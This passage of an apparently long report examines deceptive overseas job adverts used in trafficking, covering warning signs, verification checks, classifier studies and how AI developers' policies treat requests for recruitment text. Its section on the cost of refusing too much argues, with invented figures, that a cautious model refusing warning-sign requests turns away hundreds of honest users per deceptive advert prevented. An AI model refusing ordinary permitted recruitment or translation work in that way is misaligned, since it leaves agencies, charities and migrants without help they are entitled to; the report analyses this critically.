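How a recruiter behaves after the first reply can reveal more than the advert. A mention of WhatsApp is a real but limited sign of deception, since more than three-quarters of the deceptive adverts that Siraj and colleagues studied did not mention it, and many honest agencies use it because their applicants do.

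A recruiter's refusal to communicate except by message is a stronger warning sign. An impostor cannot let the applicant call the real hotel's switchboard, however well written the messages are. A legitimate agency can give its office number and the hotel's name.

The lack of a full interview is suspicious because most employers want to know whom they are hiring, though farms and cleaning companies may hire after a short phone call. An interview is weak reassurance, because recruiters for scam compounds also hold them, sometimes two, and a language model can write plausible questions for any trade.

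An offer can be suspicious whether or not it charges a fee. In *Fake Dubai jobs scam* (July 2026), Gajitos reported that 18 Filipinos had paid 1.15 million pesos in processing fees, about 64,000 each, for jobs that did not exist. But traffickers who supply people to compounds often pay for the journey and later turn the cost into a debt. Moyo and colleagues heard the same about free visas and flights in the African country they studied. A fee therefore suggests theft more than trafficking, though some lawful agencies also charge one.

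Checking who receives the money can help separate deceptive offers from lawful ones. The Philippine minister for migrant workers, Hans Leo Cacdac, tells applicants never to pay fees into a personal account, according to Khaleej Times' *Philippines to fast-track OFW job scam complaints through cybercrime investigators* (2026). A licensed agency should have a business account and issue a receipt. This check does not depend on how well the message is written, although a fraudster can open an account in a company's name.

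The recruiter may also ask for the applicant's original passport. Embassies often need it to issue a visa, so a lawful agency may hold it for a few weeks. It is alarming if the agency will not say which embassy has the passport, or keeps it after the visa has arrived.

A last-minute change of job, employer or destination is among the strongest signs of a deceptive offer. Recruiters who advertise jobs in Thailand but plan to send workers to Myanmar must eventually change their story or drive workers across the border without telling them. Better-written advertisements cannot remove this step. A lawful employer may move a worker to another branch, but a new employer or country normally requires a new contract and visa, which take time. However, this sign appears late in the process. An applicant can still go home from the airport, but someone from the recruiters' network may be with them, making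 it harder to leave.

### Travel on a tourist visa

An instruction to travel on a tourist visa and start work on arrival is probably the most useful sign of a deceptive offer that an applicant can notice before leaving. A work visa usually requires evidence, shown to the destination country's authorities, that a real employer has a real vacancy. Travelling on a tourist visa avoids this check, and often the clearance that the worker's own government requires before departure. It also leaves the worker without permission to work, so the employer can threaten to report them to the police.

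UN News reports that IOM thinks every applicant should ask about the visa before leaving. In *Seeking jobs abroad?*, Gajitos lists visit visas among the warning signs for Filipino workers.

A case from October 2026 shows why an instruction to travel as a tourist to hide the job is a stronger warning sign than several others together. Immigration officers at Mactan-Cebu airport in the Philippines stopped a 50-year-old man about to fly to Vietnam. He told them he was actually going to Russia to work as a dog handler for $3,500 a month. According to Khaleej Times' *Philippines warns of fake overseas job offers* (2026), the recruiter had contacted him on WhatsApp, arranged his papers and charged no upfront fee. An applicant who had learned only to beware of fees would have found the lack of one reassuring. But the recruiter had also told him to pose as a tourist to hide the job. Because the officers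 stopped him, nobody knows what work was waiting for him.

An instruction to hide the job is a stronger sign of deception than the type of visa. A lawful employer may invite an applicant to an interview on a visitor's visa, and some countries let visitors apply for a work permit after they arrive. In both cases the traveller can tell the border officer the truth. The household and the work offered to the woman from Jharkhand were real, but her agent needed her to lie and told her to say that she was visiting an aunt in Oman.

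A tourist visa is a strong reason to reject a job offer, but this sign does not help migrants who need no visa, such as the Lithuanians targeted by the adverts in Volodko and colleagues' study, who could work freely in most of Europe. It also fails to identify recruiters with access to genuine work visas, such as Alabuga Start and dishonest sponsors in Britain's care sector, so a work visa is only a weak reason to accept an offer.

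A recruiter can use generative AI to claim, in good Bengali or Swahili, that the tourist visa is a formality the company will sort out later, or to produce a fake image of a work visa. Neither changes what the embassy will tell an applicant who asks, so a tourist visa should remain a useful warning sign as long as applicants do ask.

### Facts that the recruiter does not control

The investigators in Moyo and colleagues' study use an advert's wording only to decide whether to investigate it. They then look up the company in a public register and compare its address and contact details with those in the advert. If the details differ or doubts remain, they may ask the company whether it placed the advert. They also use an app that shows the name linked to a phone number and whether people have reported the number as spam.

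Then they ring the recruiter and pose as applicants. Among other things, they ask whether it would matter that they had no legal right to work in the country. Every suspected trafficker they rang while the researcher was present said it would be no problem. An honest employer would normally object, because they could face a penalty for hiring someone illegally. The answer does not prove trafficking, since an employer who is not a trafficker but wants cheap, undocumented labour might say the same.

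These checks are useful because the evidence comes from someone other than the recruiter. A dishonest recruiter can put any licence number in an advert and use a language model to produce a professional-looking certificate, but neither adds an entry to the government's register. To pass the check, the recruiter has to obtain a licence, bribe an official or steal the identity of a licensed agency. All three take more effort than correcting a spelling mistake, and the first two involve contact with people who could report the recruiter.

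Stealing an identity is the easiest of the three. Finding the agency's name in the register confirms only that the agency exists. The applicant also needs to call the number in the register, not the one in the advert, and ask whether the agency employs this recruiter and has this vacancy.

Details repeated across adverts are another kind of evidence outside the text. Moyo and colleagues found that suspected traffickers often changed an old advert slightly and posted it again, sometimes from the same account. A model can reword the whole advert in seconds, so matching sentences will become less common. But the recruiter still needs a phone number that someone answers and a place to meet applicants, and the organisation keeps records of both.

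External checks also have gaps. Some countries have no public register of licensed agencies, or one that is out of date. Village subagents may not be listed even when the agency they work for is. A licence shows that a government once approved an agency, but it does not guarantee the agency's current conduct.

### What official lists include

Pakistan's Bureau of Emigration and Overseas Employment issued a list of warning signs in September 2026, according to Daily Pakistan. They include high pay for minimal qualifications, quick hiring without a proper interview, easy or guaranteed visas, and free tickets, meals and accommodation. Other signs include companies with no verifiable office or registration, contact only through WhatsApp, Telegram or social media, work on a visit or tourist visa, demands for the original passport, and changes to the job, employer or destination at the airport.

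Gulf News' *Dream job or dangerous trap?* describes a shorter list, published by two Philippine agencies, of five signs that a recruiter is tricking people into joining a foreign army. Three resemble Pakistan's: very high pay offered online or through messaging apps, free travel and accommodation, and instructions to travel as a tourist or by an irregular route. The other two, forced military service and demands for money in return for release, are harms that happen after arrival, too late to serve as warnings.

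Neither list, as reported, mentions spelling or grammar, so language models have not made the lists obsolete. But both lists give every sign the same weight, which could lead an applicant to worry as much about free meals as about being told to lie at the border. Gulf News does add that some legitimate employers also pay for travel and accommodation.

Both governments also recommend checks, which are more useful than the signs. Pakistan advises workers to confirm the employer's registration, office and ownership, get a written contract, and travel only on a valid work visa. It also advises them to use a licensed Overseas Employment Promoter (a private recruitment agency) and obtain clearance from the Protector of Emigrants, a government office. The Philippines advises applicants to check that the Department of Migrant Workers has licensed the agency and approved its job order, which permits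 it to recruit for a particular vacancy. The department then issues an overseas employment certificate to each worker who has a valid work visa. Cacdac has cut the advice to three points: a licensed agency, an approved job order, and no payments to a personal account.

In 2026, IOM and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process launched a campaign that takes a similar approach. Freedom Collaborative's *Helping People Spot Deceptive Job Offers Before Trafficking Occurs* says the campaign encourages people to verify offers and ask questions, because awareness alone is not enough.

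### Two offers for the same hotel job

Suppose a woman in Manila sees two adverts for a room attendant at the same hotel in Dubai. A small licensed agency hiring for the hotel's new wing wrote one in a hurry. The other comes from a recruiter who has never spoken to the hotel and plans to send her somewhere else.

| Feature | Lawful offer | Deceptive offer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Clumsy English with emojis | Faultless English and Tagalog |
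| Tone | Urgent | Calm |
| Vacancies | 40 | One |
| Experience | None needed | Two years |
| Duties | One vague line | A detailed list |
| Pay | $500 a month | $500 a month |
| Flight and housing | Free | Free |
| Contact | WhatsApp only, at first | Email and a website |
| Interview | Ten-minute phone call | Long video call |
| Recruitment fee | None | None |
| Agency licence | In the official register | Belongs to a different agency |
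| Job order | Approved | None |
| Hotel's reply to a phone call | Confirms the vacancy | Has never heard of the recruiter |
| Visa | Work visa | Tourist visa, with a promise to change it later |
| What to say at the airport | The truth | That she is going on holiday |

A simple checklist of warning signs would mislead the woman here. The lawful offer has eight common signs: poor writing, urgency, mass hiring, no experience needed, vague duties, free travel and housing, contact by WhatsApp and a superficial interview. The deceptive offer has only one, free travel and housing. If she rejected any offer with three or more signs, she would turn down the real job and keep the false one. Pay and fees are the same in both offers, so they do not help her either.

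The last five rows give the opposite result. She can check the licence and the job order with the Department of Migrant Workers, and she can phone the hotel to ask whether it has the vacancy. She can tell without any checks that she is expected to lie at the airport. Had the recruiter used generative AI for the whole deceptive advert, it could have improved the answers in the upper part of the table, but not these five.

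She may not get all five in time. The recruiter might not mention the tourist visa until the ticket arrives, the day before the flight. In that case, she could rely only on the register and the hotel, and she would have to think of contacting them even though the offer looked respectable.

The table would not help her detect deception about how she will be treated after she arrives. If the agency is licensed, the hotel is real and the work visa is genuine, but the hotel's manager intends to lock away her passport and pay half the agreed wage, every row would match the lawful offer, including the hotel's reply on the phone. Her best source of information would be someone who works there now or has recently left, provided that she finds this person herself and they can speak freely.

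## How well can software detect deceptive job adverts?

A job site with 100,000 adverts cannot phone every employer, so software that picks out the adverts most worth checking would save a lot of work. Several research teams have built programs that do this with more than 90% success on their own test data. However, the test adverts were much like the ones the programs had learned from, and no test clearly compares honest and dishonest offers of work abroad.

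Precision and recall measure how well such a program works. Precision is the share of flagged adverts that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive adverts that the program flags. A program that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision equals the base rate, the share of all examined adverts that are deceptive. Test collections usually have a far higher base rate than a real job site, which makes precision look better than it would be in use.

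### A label made from phone numbers

A program needs thousands of examples with known answers to learn from, but courts and charities confirm few cases of trafficking, so researchers look for other evidence to use instead. *Tracing the Unseen*, the 2024 study of Chinese-language job sites in the United States, found such evidence in a random check of 15 secretarial adverts. At least one invited applicants to an interview at a hotel and gave a phone number that had also appeared on an escort site. The study did not train a detector, but two of its three authors later used this observation to build one at the University of Southern California.

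In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) started with 96 job adverts on the classified ads site Craigslist. Craigslist restricts automated copying, so they turned to ten Chinese- and Russian-language job boards and one escort site that had adverts or phone numbers in common with Craigslist. They copied all 187,213 posts on these sites and searched Google for the phone numbers. If the number in a job advert also appeared on an escort site, they labelled the advert "risky", and otherwise "safe". After removing duplicates, they had 85,841 adverts in English, Chinese and Russian, of which 2,816 (3.3%) were labelled risky.

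Police also look for phone numbers shared between job adverts and escort sites to find suspects, and a recruiter cannot hide a shared number by writing a better advert. But a shared number does not show that anyone was deceived or forced. A massage business may sell sex openly with willing staff, and phone companies reissue old numbers. The "safe" label is even less reliable, because it covers adverts from every trafficker whose number never appears on an escort site, including those who recruit for farms, fishing boats and scam compounds. A program could therefore learn these labels perfectly and still miss an advert for a false office job in Bangkok.

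If a job advert's phone number also appears on an escort site, a simple search will find it. A language-based detector is useful only for finding recruiters who use separate phones for job and escort adverts. Zhou and colleagues hope that these recruiters write like the ones they could identify, but they cannot test this with their data, in which these recruiters' adverts are labelled safe. Some of the detector's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

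### Four classifiers and a vote

The researchers used two existing models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3, to convert each advert into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even in different languages, so a Russian advert for a nanny should have an embedding close to that of a Chinese one. They deleted the phone numbers beforehand so that the programs could not memorise them.

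They then trained four kinds of classifier to sort adverts into risky and safe. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and uses the total to estimate the probability that the advert is risky. XGBoost builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The other two were neural networks, one of them a small language model called DistilBERT. The team trained each classifier on a sample of 5,632 adverts, half of them risky, and on a sample of 17,149 that were mostly safe. They split the adverts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. In the results table, the classifiers got between 80% and 92% of adverts right.

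The last step combined all the classifiers by majority vote. The study's text reports a precision of 99% and a recall of 94% for risky adverts, but its results table gives 96% and 99%. The table's F1 score, which combines the two measures, is 0.96. This is closer to the score calculated from the text's figures (0.964) than from the table's (0.975), so the text is probably right. However, the accuracy of 94% in the same row fits neither pair of figures on a balanced sample.

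Zhou and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to judge the adverts without training them on the data. DeepSeek v3.2 matched the label 81% of the time, Gemini 63% and Qwen3-8B only 27%. Adding rules and a worked example raised Qwen3-8B to 42% and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 12% to 81%, but left Gemini unchanged and slightly lowered DeepSeek. The results therefore depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request.

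The comparison also puts these models at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers prompted them to look for signs of trafficking or forced labour but scored their answers against labels based on where a phone number had appeared. Flagging a restaurant job with no stated pay, for example, might be sensible but still count as wrong.

### What the classifiers may have learned instead

When Zhou and colleagues ran the ensemble on their wider collection, it flagged 9,558 of 16,041 adverts for massage jobs. Their figures on job locations imply about 11,000 flagged adverts in total, so roughly 87% were for massage jobs. A filter that flagged every massage job would have caught all of these, along with some 6,500 massage adverts that the ensemble passed. The ensemble therefore does more than recognise the industry, but much of its success could come from doing that.

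The classifiers may also have learned to recognise websites. The researchers began with 1,605 risky adverts and added 1,211 web pages, found through Google, that contained the same phone numbers. Of the 20 sites they list, ten have no safe adverts at all, presumably because the researchers reached them only by searching for risky numbers. Those ten sites supplied 44% of the risky posts before the researchers removed duplicates. If pages from one of these sites share a standard heading or layout, a classifier could score well by recognising it, without learning anything about recruitment. The same recruiter may also have posted similar adverts on several sites. Unless the researchers kept all adverts with the same phone number together when splitting the data, they tested the classifiers partly on recruiters whose adverts were also in the training data.

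Some of the study's findings about recruiters have the same weakness. About 54% of risky adverts, but only 6% of safe ones, were on sites whose addresses name no city or region. The researchers suggest that exploitative recruiters may prefer sites that reveal less, but the added sites alone could produce this pattern. The study also reports that phone contact is strongly associated with risk, but under its labelling rule, only adverts with a phone number could count as risky.

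To check the labels, human coders read 420 adverts and looked for common indicators of trafficking. They found at least one in 239 of the 250 adverts labelled risky (95.6%) and in nine of the 170 labelled safe (5.3%). The second figure is surprisingly low, because Volodko and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite for the indicators, found at least one in 98.4% of ordinary Lithuanian adverts for work abroad. Accommodation may explain part of the difference, since nearly all the Lithuanian adverts offered it and Zhou and colleagues do not mention it among their examples of indicators. But their examples do include requests to make contact outside the site, and about half of the adverts in their wider collection gave a phone number as the main contact, so the coders must have applied this indicator narrowly. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the coders knew each advert's label, which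 could have influenced them. Even if the coders did not know, the audit shows only that the risky adverts looked suspicious.

All the jobs were in the United States, and many readers of these sites already live there. An advert in Dhaka for a job in Qatar uses different words, and its reader usually cannot visit the workplace.

### Adverts with known outcomes

Siraj and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by using adverts that had led to documented forced labour. They held back 93 adverts for testing, 33 deceptive and 60 lawful. Their preferred program, which examined both the text and the pictures, caught all 33. Its published scores imply that it also flagged about four lawful adverts. Another version flagged no lawful adverts but missed four deceptive ones.

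The study also simulated an analyst with time to read only 33 of the 93 adverts. The analyst would find 30 of the deceptive adverts by reading in the order the program ranked them, compared with 16 if they were ranked by a simple count of suspicious words and about 12 in random order. To find 90% of the deceptive adverts, the analyst would have to read 32 adverts using the program's ranking and 79 using the word count.

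These labels are better than phone numbers, but the test is small and probably too easy. Most of the lawful adverts seem to have been for domestic jobs, so words about visas alone did much to distinguish the deceptive ones. Pictures provided about 36% of the information the program relied on, partly because the deceptive adverts used blurrier ones, which can now be replaced using image generators. Sixty lawful adverts are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate, since a program that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of nearly 5%.

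### When deceptive adverts are rare

The false-alarm rate, the share of lawful adverts that a program flags, matters greatly because nearly all adverts on a real site are lawful. Suppose that the ensemble's 99% precision and 94% recall come from a balanced sample of 1,000 risky and 1,000 safe adverts. It would catch 940 risky adverts and, at 99% precision, wrongly flag about 9.5 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.95%.

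The table applies these rates to a site with 100,000 adverts, treating "risky" as if it meant "deceptive". The last row uses the figures from the study's results table, which imply a false-alarm rate of about 4.1%.

| | 3.3% are deceptive | 0.1% are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive adverts | 3,300 | 100 |
| Deceptive adverts flagged | 3,102 | 94 |
| Lawful adverts flagged | 918 | 949 |
| Precision | 77% | 9% |
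| Precision with the results table's figures | 45% | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes at the lower base rate, but there are far fewer deceptive adverts. The program's precision, the share of flagged adverts that are deceptive, therefore falls from about three in four to one in eleven. The disagreement between the study's text and its table also matters more than it first appeared, since it changes the precision by a factor of almost two in one column and four in the other.

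This result assumes a balanced test sample, which the study does not confirm. If one in five adverts in the test was risky, the false-alarm rate would be 0.24%, and precision at the lower base rate would be about 28%. Nobody knows the true base rate on any large job site. The 3.3% figure is the share of risky adverts in the study's own collection, and it would have been 1.9% without the added web pages.

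The results for office jobs show the effect of a low base rate. The ensemble flagged 262 of 37,246 clerical adverts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, it would have flagged about 350 even if all the adverts had been safe. The false-alarm rate for office jobs must therefore be below 0.95%, but the count alone is not evidence that any of the 262 flagged adverts were risky.

A precision of 9% can still be useful. A reviewer who reads only the flagged adverts will find a deceptive one in every 11, instead of one in every 1,000. This suits the investigators in *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online*, who use an advert's wording only to choose what to check. The same precision is too low for automatic deletion, which would remove ten lawful adverts for each deceptive one.

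Tests on phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or other private information, show the same effect. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a set of emails, half of them phishing, and it classified 95% correctly. With the same instructions, on a second set in which 10% were phishing, 58% of the emails it flagged as phishing actually were. The second set contained only 20 phishing emails, so the 58% figure is uncertain.

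Recall is even harder to measure on a real site, because nobody has a list of the deceptive adverts that got through. *Fake Job Ads Are Everywhere* (Shibu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn says it removes 98.7% of identified scam and spam content before members see it, but that percentage excludes anything LinkedIn has not identified. Shibu also describes an unemployed copywriter in Chicago who says he has helped find and remove nearly 60,000 fake job posts, most of them on LinkedIn.

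### Unfamiliar scams and other languages

Most research on fake job adverts concerns fraud in general, not trafficking, and a post written to steal a deposit may read quite differently from one that recruits for forced labour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites an earlier program that reached 97.4% accuracy on EMSCAD, a public collection of 17,880 job posts that researchers still use. When most posts are genuine, accuracy can overstate how well a program detects fakes. If 5% of the posts on a site were fake, a program that labelled every post genuine would be 95% accurate.

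Trained classifiers tend to do well on material like their training data and worse on anything new. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on classifying 2,742 messages and posts as scam, clean or uncertain. The two best models scored only 64% and 65%. A trained classifier scored lower than both and did poorly on scams from sources it had not seen, while the language models did better on them. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite ranking, probably because they tested their classifiers on adverts from the same collection used to train them. Recruiters can change the job, the country and the wording within a day, so performance on new material matters more than performance on familiar material.

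Topcuoglu and colleagues labelled 802 of the samples (29%) "uncertain", meaning that even experts could not classify them without outside information such as the sender's address. A better program would not solve that problem. Job adverts probably have a similar limit, since a false advert can be word for word the same as a real one.

General-purpose models can also raise too many false alarms. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini flagged 351 harmless messages as scams, whereas a small model trained for the task made four errors in 1,426 cases.

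False alarms can be more common in languages other than English. Hasan and colleagues translated 170 legitimate emails into Bengali (Bangla), Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of them in English and an average of 24.1% in translation. GPT-4o's rate rose from 10.0% to 13.7% and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. False alarms were most common in Bengali. The test used 2025 models and machine translations, so newer models reading emails by native speakers may do much better. Still, a low false-alarm rate in English doesn't guarantee a low rate in Bengali, so anyone who wants to screen Bengali adverts would need to measure the rate in that language.

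### Why "written by AI" does not mean "deceptive"

Recruiters now use language models, so a platform might try to catch them by detecting AI-written text. Many detectors measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose likely words and human writing is usually less predictable. Other detectors are trained on examples of human and AI writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tests 13 public detectors of these kinds for false positives on academic English by non-native writers.

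AI detectors have difficulty with job adverts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that most detectors have a recommended minimum length because they are unreliable on short texts. Turnitin, which sells software to universities, suggests at least 300 words, and many adverts are shorter. Detectors also produce only a verdict and a score, so an employer accused of using AI has no evidence to check, unlike one accused of copying, who can ask to see the original.

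Detectors also make more mistakes with certain writers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test in which seven detectors labelled a large proportion of English essays by Chinese students as AI-written but rarely mislabelled those by native speakers. It also reports more false positives on formal, formulaic prose, which adverts often resemble. *CEAID* (2025), a study of Central European languages, cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged human writing more often when it had been machine-translated into English. A detector could easily flag an honest advert that a recruitment agency in Kathmandu wrote in Nepali and translated with software.

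Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not by itself separate deceptive adverts from lawful ones, because lawful employers use the same tools. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that 3 to 4% of LinkedIn vacancies contained AI-modified text. The share approached 10% in engineering and sales adverts from small companies. Those data end around October 2023, and the figures are probably much higher now. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) cites research by Wiles and Horton, which found that employers who received AI help with writing adverts posted more vacancies but did not fill more of them. If this happens widely, reviewers will have more lawful adverts to read for every deceptive one.

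The use of AI to write an advert cannot be strong evidence of deception as long as many honest employers also use AI and lawful adverts vastly outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.1% of all adverts are deceptive, and that AI is used to write 60% of deceptive adverts and 30% of lawful ones. If a detector identified every AI-written advert without error, only about one in 500 of the adverts it flagged would be deceptive. It would also miss the 40% of deceptive adverts that people wrote themselves or copied from real vacancies.

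A more useful test would measure how well software detects deceptive adverts written by AI. *Fraud-R1* (2025) includes fake job posts in English and Chinese, which researchers generated with a language model to test whether other models would recognise the fraud. These posts help compare models, but real recruiters may write quite different adverts. Most of Siraj and colleagues' adverts are too old for this test, so it would need newer ones from confirmed cases, with some record of how the recruiters wrote them.

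### Who bears the cost of false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between employers. For example, a site might carry 90,000 lawful adverts from large companies and 10,000 from small ones. If the detection software wrongly flags 0.5% of the first group and 5% of the second, it flags 450 adverts from large companies and 500 from small ones. The overall rate is 0.95%, but small employers place a tenth of the lawful adverts and receive more than half of the false alarms.

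Siraj and colleagues warn of this bias in their own program but have not yet measured its error rates by nationality, type of employer or sector. They call this essential before anyone uses the program on a large scale. A multinational has staff who can contest the removal of an advert, while a guesthouse owner may notice only that no one has applied.

Removing genuine adverts also harms jobseekers. If a site removes an advert for a real job in Dubai, an applicant in Manila never learns of it and may turn to an acquaintance's private offer, which no software checks. The harm would be greatest for people who depend on small agencies or read adverts in languages the software handles badly.

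If software flags an advert for massage work, the police could get involved. Zhou and colleagues warn that false positives may cause excessive surveillance of stigmatised industries and unintended enforcement against them. Migrants without legal status face a greater danger because they could be deported after a police visit meant to protect them. The researchers therefore want a person to review every flagged advert before anyone acts on it.

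Missing a deceptive advert can do far more harm than wrongly delaying a lawful one, since a person who answers a deceptive advert may end up in forced labour. This justifies accepting many false alarms if flagged adverts only get an extra check, but not if they are deleted or reported to the police. Siraj and colleagues suggest that labour inspectorates could flag adverts with a risk score above 0.35, while platforms could wait for 0.75 to avoid blocking lawful jobs. They also recommend verifying high-scoring adverts further instead of rejecting them automatically.

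If a site marked low-scoring adverts as "screened", jobseekers would probably find the deceptive ones among them more convincing. At a recall of 94%, the software would miss six of every 100 deceptive adverts.

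## How should an AI model respond to requests for recruitment text?

A job site can screen an advert only after a recruiter has posted it. The developer of a language model can act earlier, when someone asks the model to write or translate the advert. Deciding when to act is difficult because recruitment text can be used to traffic workers, yet nearly all requests for it are lawful.

### An absolute ban and an ordinary request

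Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) prohibits slavery and servitude. Article 8 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) repeats the ban, which states may not suspend even in a public emergency. The Covenant also prohibits forced labour, with a few exceptions such as military service, none of which would cover supplying workers to a scam compound.

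Neither text mentions people who write adverts, so the argument for refusing to help rests on complicity. Someone who writes a false job offer, knowing that guards will lock the applicants in, takes part in what happens to them. A developer would normally weigh the harm a request could do against its value to the user, but a trafficker's wish to fill a compound deserves no weight.

Refusing may not stop a trafficker, who can write the advert by hand or use another model. This matters a great deal when the user's purpose is unknown, but it is a poor excuse for knowingly helping, just as a printer who knows what the leaflets are for cannot justify printing them because another printer would.

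A model does not know things the way a human printer does, but in practice its help is "knowing" when the user has stated a harmful purpose or wants applicants told something the user has already revealed to be false. The developer, who trains the model to respond to such evidence, is responsible.

A ban on assisting slavery cannot cover every request that might contribute to it, because the same standard would stop airlines from selling one-way tickets to Bangkok. When the purpose of a request is unknown, the developer has a duty to take reasonable care. The model should consider what the user has disclosed and avoid adding false claims. It should also be more cautious when its help would make serious harm much easier to commit.

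### The cost of refusing too much

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most users mean harm, because the potential harm is small or the benefit to other users is large.

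Even when few users are dishonest, Anthropic wants Claude to also consider how severe the harm would be and how much its help would add to what is freely available. For a job advert, the harm could be extreme, but Claude's help adds little.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people each ask a model for an advert for work abroad, and 100 of them want a deceptive one. A cautious model that refuses whenever it finds certain warning signs turns away 60 of the dishonest users and 5% of the honest ones, or 4,995 people. If nine in ten of the dishonest users it refuses then write the advert themselves or use another model, the refusals prevent six deceptive adverts, and more than 800 honest users are refused for each advert prevented.

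One could still argue for refusing these requests, because the hour an honest agency might lose is small compared with the two years a trafficking victim might lose. Whether refusal is worthwhile depends mainly on how many dishonest recruiters would give up. Probably almost none would if they were refused adverts, which are easy to copy or write by hand. More might if they were refused help with long conversations in a language they cannot read.

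Refusals can also harm the people they are meant to protect. If an agency in Dhaka cannot get a Bengali translation, it may send workers an English contract they cannot read. A charity may have to delay a warning leaflet, and a migrant who gets no answer about a suspicious offer may ask the recruiter instead. Anthropic tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful response is safe, and notes that Claude does not need to act as the last line of defence.

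### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans users from facilitating human trafficking. It also prohibits scams, falsified employment records, fake personas and deceptive practices that exploit a person's economic situation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban illicit activities, fraud, scams and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but do not mention trafficking by name.

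Both companies also publish instructions for their models. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, lists human trafficking and forced labour among the harms that its models should never facilitate. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, but trafficking is not on it. Claude therefore has to weigh a recruitment request as it would most other risky requests. The difference may matter little in practice, because hardly anyone who asks for an advert says that it is for trafficking.

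OpenAI gives more specific guidance on uncertain cases. A model should refuse once the user has indicated an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intentions. OpenAI leaves scams mainly to enforcement outside the model, because the violation usually lies in how people use the text.

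A separate rule lets OpenAI's models translate restricted or sensitive material that the user supplies. The company reasons that the user already has the material and could translate it with many other tools. The first reason does not fit job adverts well, because the recruiter wants to reach people who could not read the original. But the rule does not override the ban on facilitating illicit behaviour, so a user who reveals that the offer is false should not get a translation.

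The companies also restrict how recruiters use AI with applicants. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and wants a qualified person to review any AI recommendation to reject a candidate. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes automated actions in employment and migration. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* also prohibits using ChatGPT agent, which can act on websites for a user, for impersonation or false testimonials.

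### Five requests

These rules leave much to judgement, as five invented requests illustrate.

If an agency that says it is licensed asks for a Nepali translation of an advert for warehouse work in Qatar, the model should translate it, even though it cannot check the licence. The translation will let workers read the terms if the agency is telling the truth, and a lying agency could have used any other translation tool.

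The translation should keep every fee, deduction and condition in the original. If the English is unclear about who pays for the flight, the model should point this out rather than choose the more attractive reading. It should refuse if the agency wants a fee left out of the Nepali version only, or has mentioned that the real wage is lower than advertised.

If a trainer at a charity asks for the warning signs of a deceptive job offer, the model should answer fully and explain which signs are weak. Free accommodation, for example, is common in lawful offers too. A trafficker could ask the same question, but police and governments already publish such lists. The answer would change if the user supplied an advert and asked the model to remove the signs from it.

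When a worker pastes in a job offer and asks whether it is genuine, the model should explain that it cannot confirm the offer from its wording, because a false advert can be identical to a real one. It should then identify the claims that the worker can check with someone other than the recruiter. Refusing to help would be a bad mistake, and so would reassuring the worker based on the text alone. If the recruiter has told the worker to hide the job from border officials, the model should advise against travelling.

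The worker's situation also affects the answer. Someone who flies tomorrow needs the one or two most useful checks, not a list of 15. Someone whose employer has already taken their passport needs emergency contacts and a warning that the employer may be reading their messages.

In the fourth request, a recruiter wants an advert to promise a work permit but has said that the workers will travel on tourist visas and start on arrival. The model should not write the promise. It does not have to decide whether this is trafficking, because the recruiter has revealed that the promise is false, and the lie could leave workers without legal status.

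Leaving out the promise of permits would not be enough, because the advert would still lead people to work illegally. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a flatmate advert that excludes people of one race, and the model writes it without the exclusion. That works because the rest of the flatmate advert is harmless.

The model can ask what permission to work the migrants will have and when they will get it. This question is about the job rather than the user's intentions, and an honest recruiter has to answer it to produce an accurate advert. If the workers can legally apply for a permit after they arrive, and will start work only once they have it, the model can write an advert that explains this. If the recruiter confirms that people will work without permission, the model should refuse. A recruiter could lie about the visa to get the advert, but Anthropic argues that at least part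 of the responsibility then shifts to the recruiter.

The last user wants a message persuading candidates not to tell their families about the job. The model should refuse, even if nothing else in the conversation suggests trafficking. An employer may have good reason to keep a client's name or a salary confidential, but hardly ever has good reason to stop relatives from knowing where someone is going. Relatives are often the first to object to a suspicious job and to raise the alarm if a worker disappears. Anthropic allows Claude to remain wary for the rest of a conversation in which a user has expressed harmful intent. Claude might therefore also decline to translate this user's advert, though it would have translated the same advert for someone else.

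The answer would be different if the worker were asking. A woman leaving a violent husband may need to keep her new job secret from him and his relatives, and she is entitled to decide whom to tell. The model could help her plan this and suggest that she give her address to someone she trusts.

### Analysis, fiction and usable text

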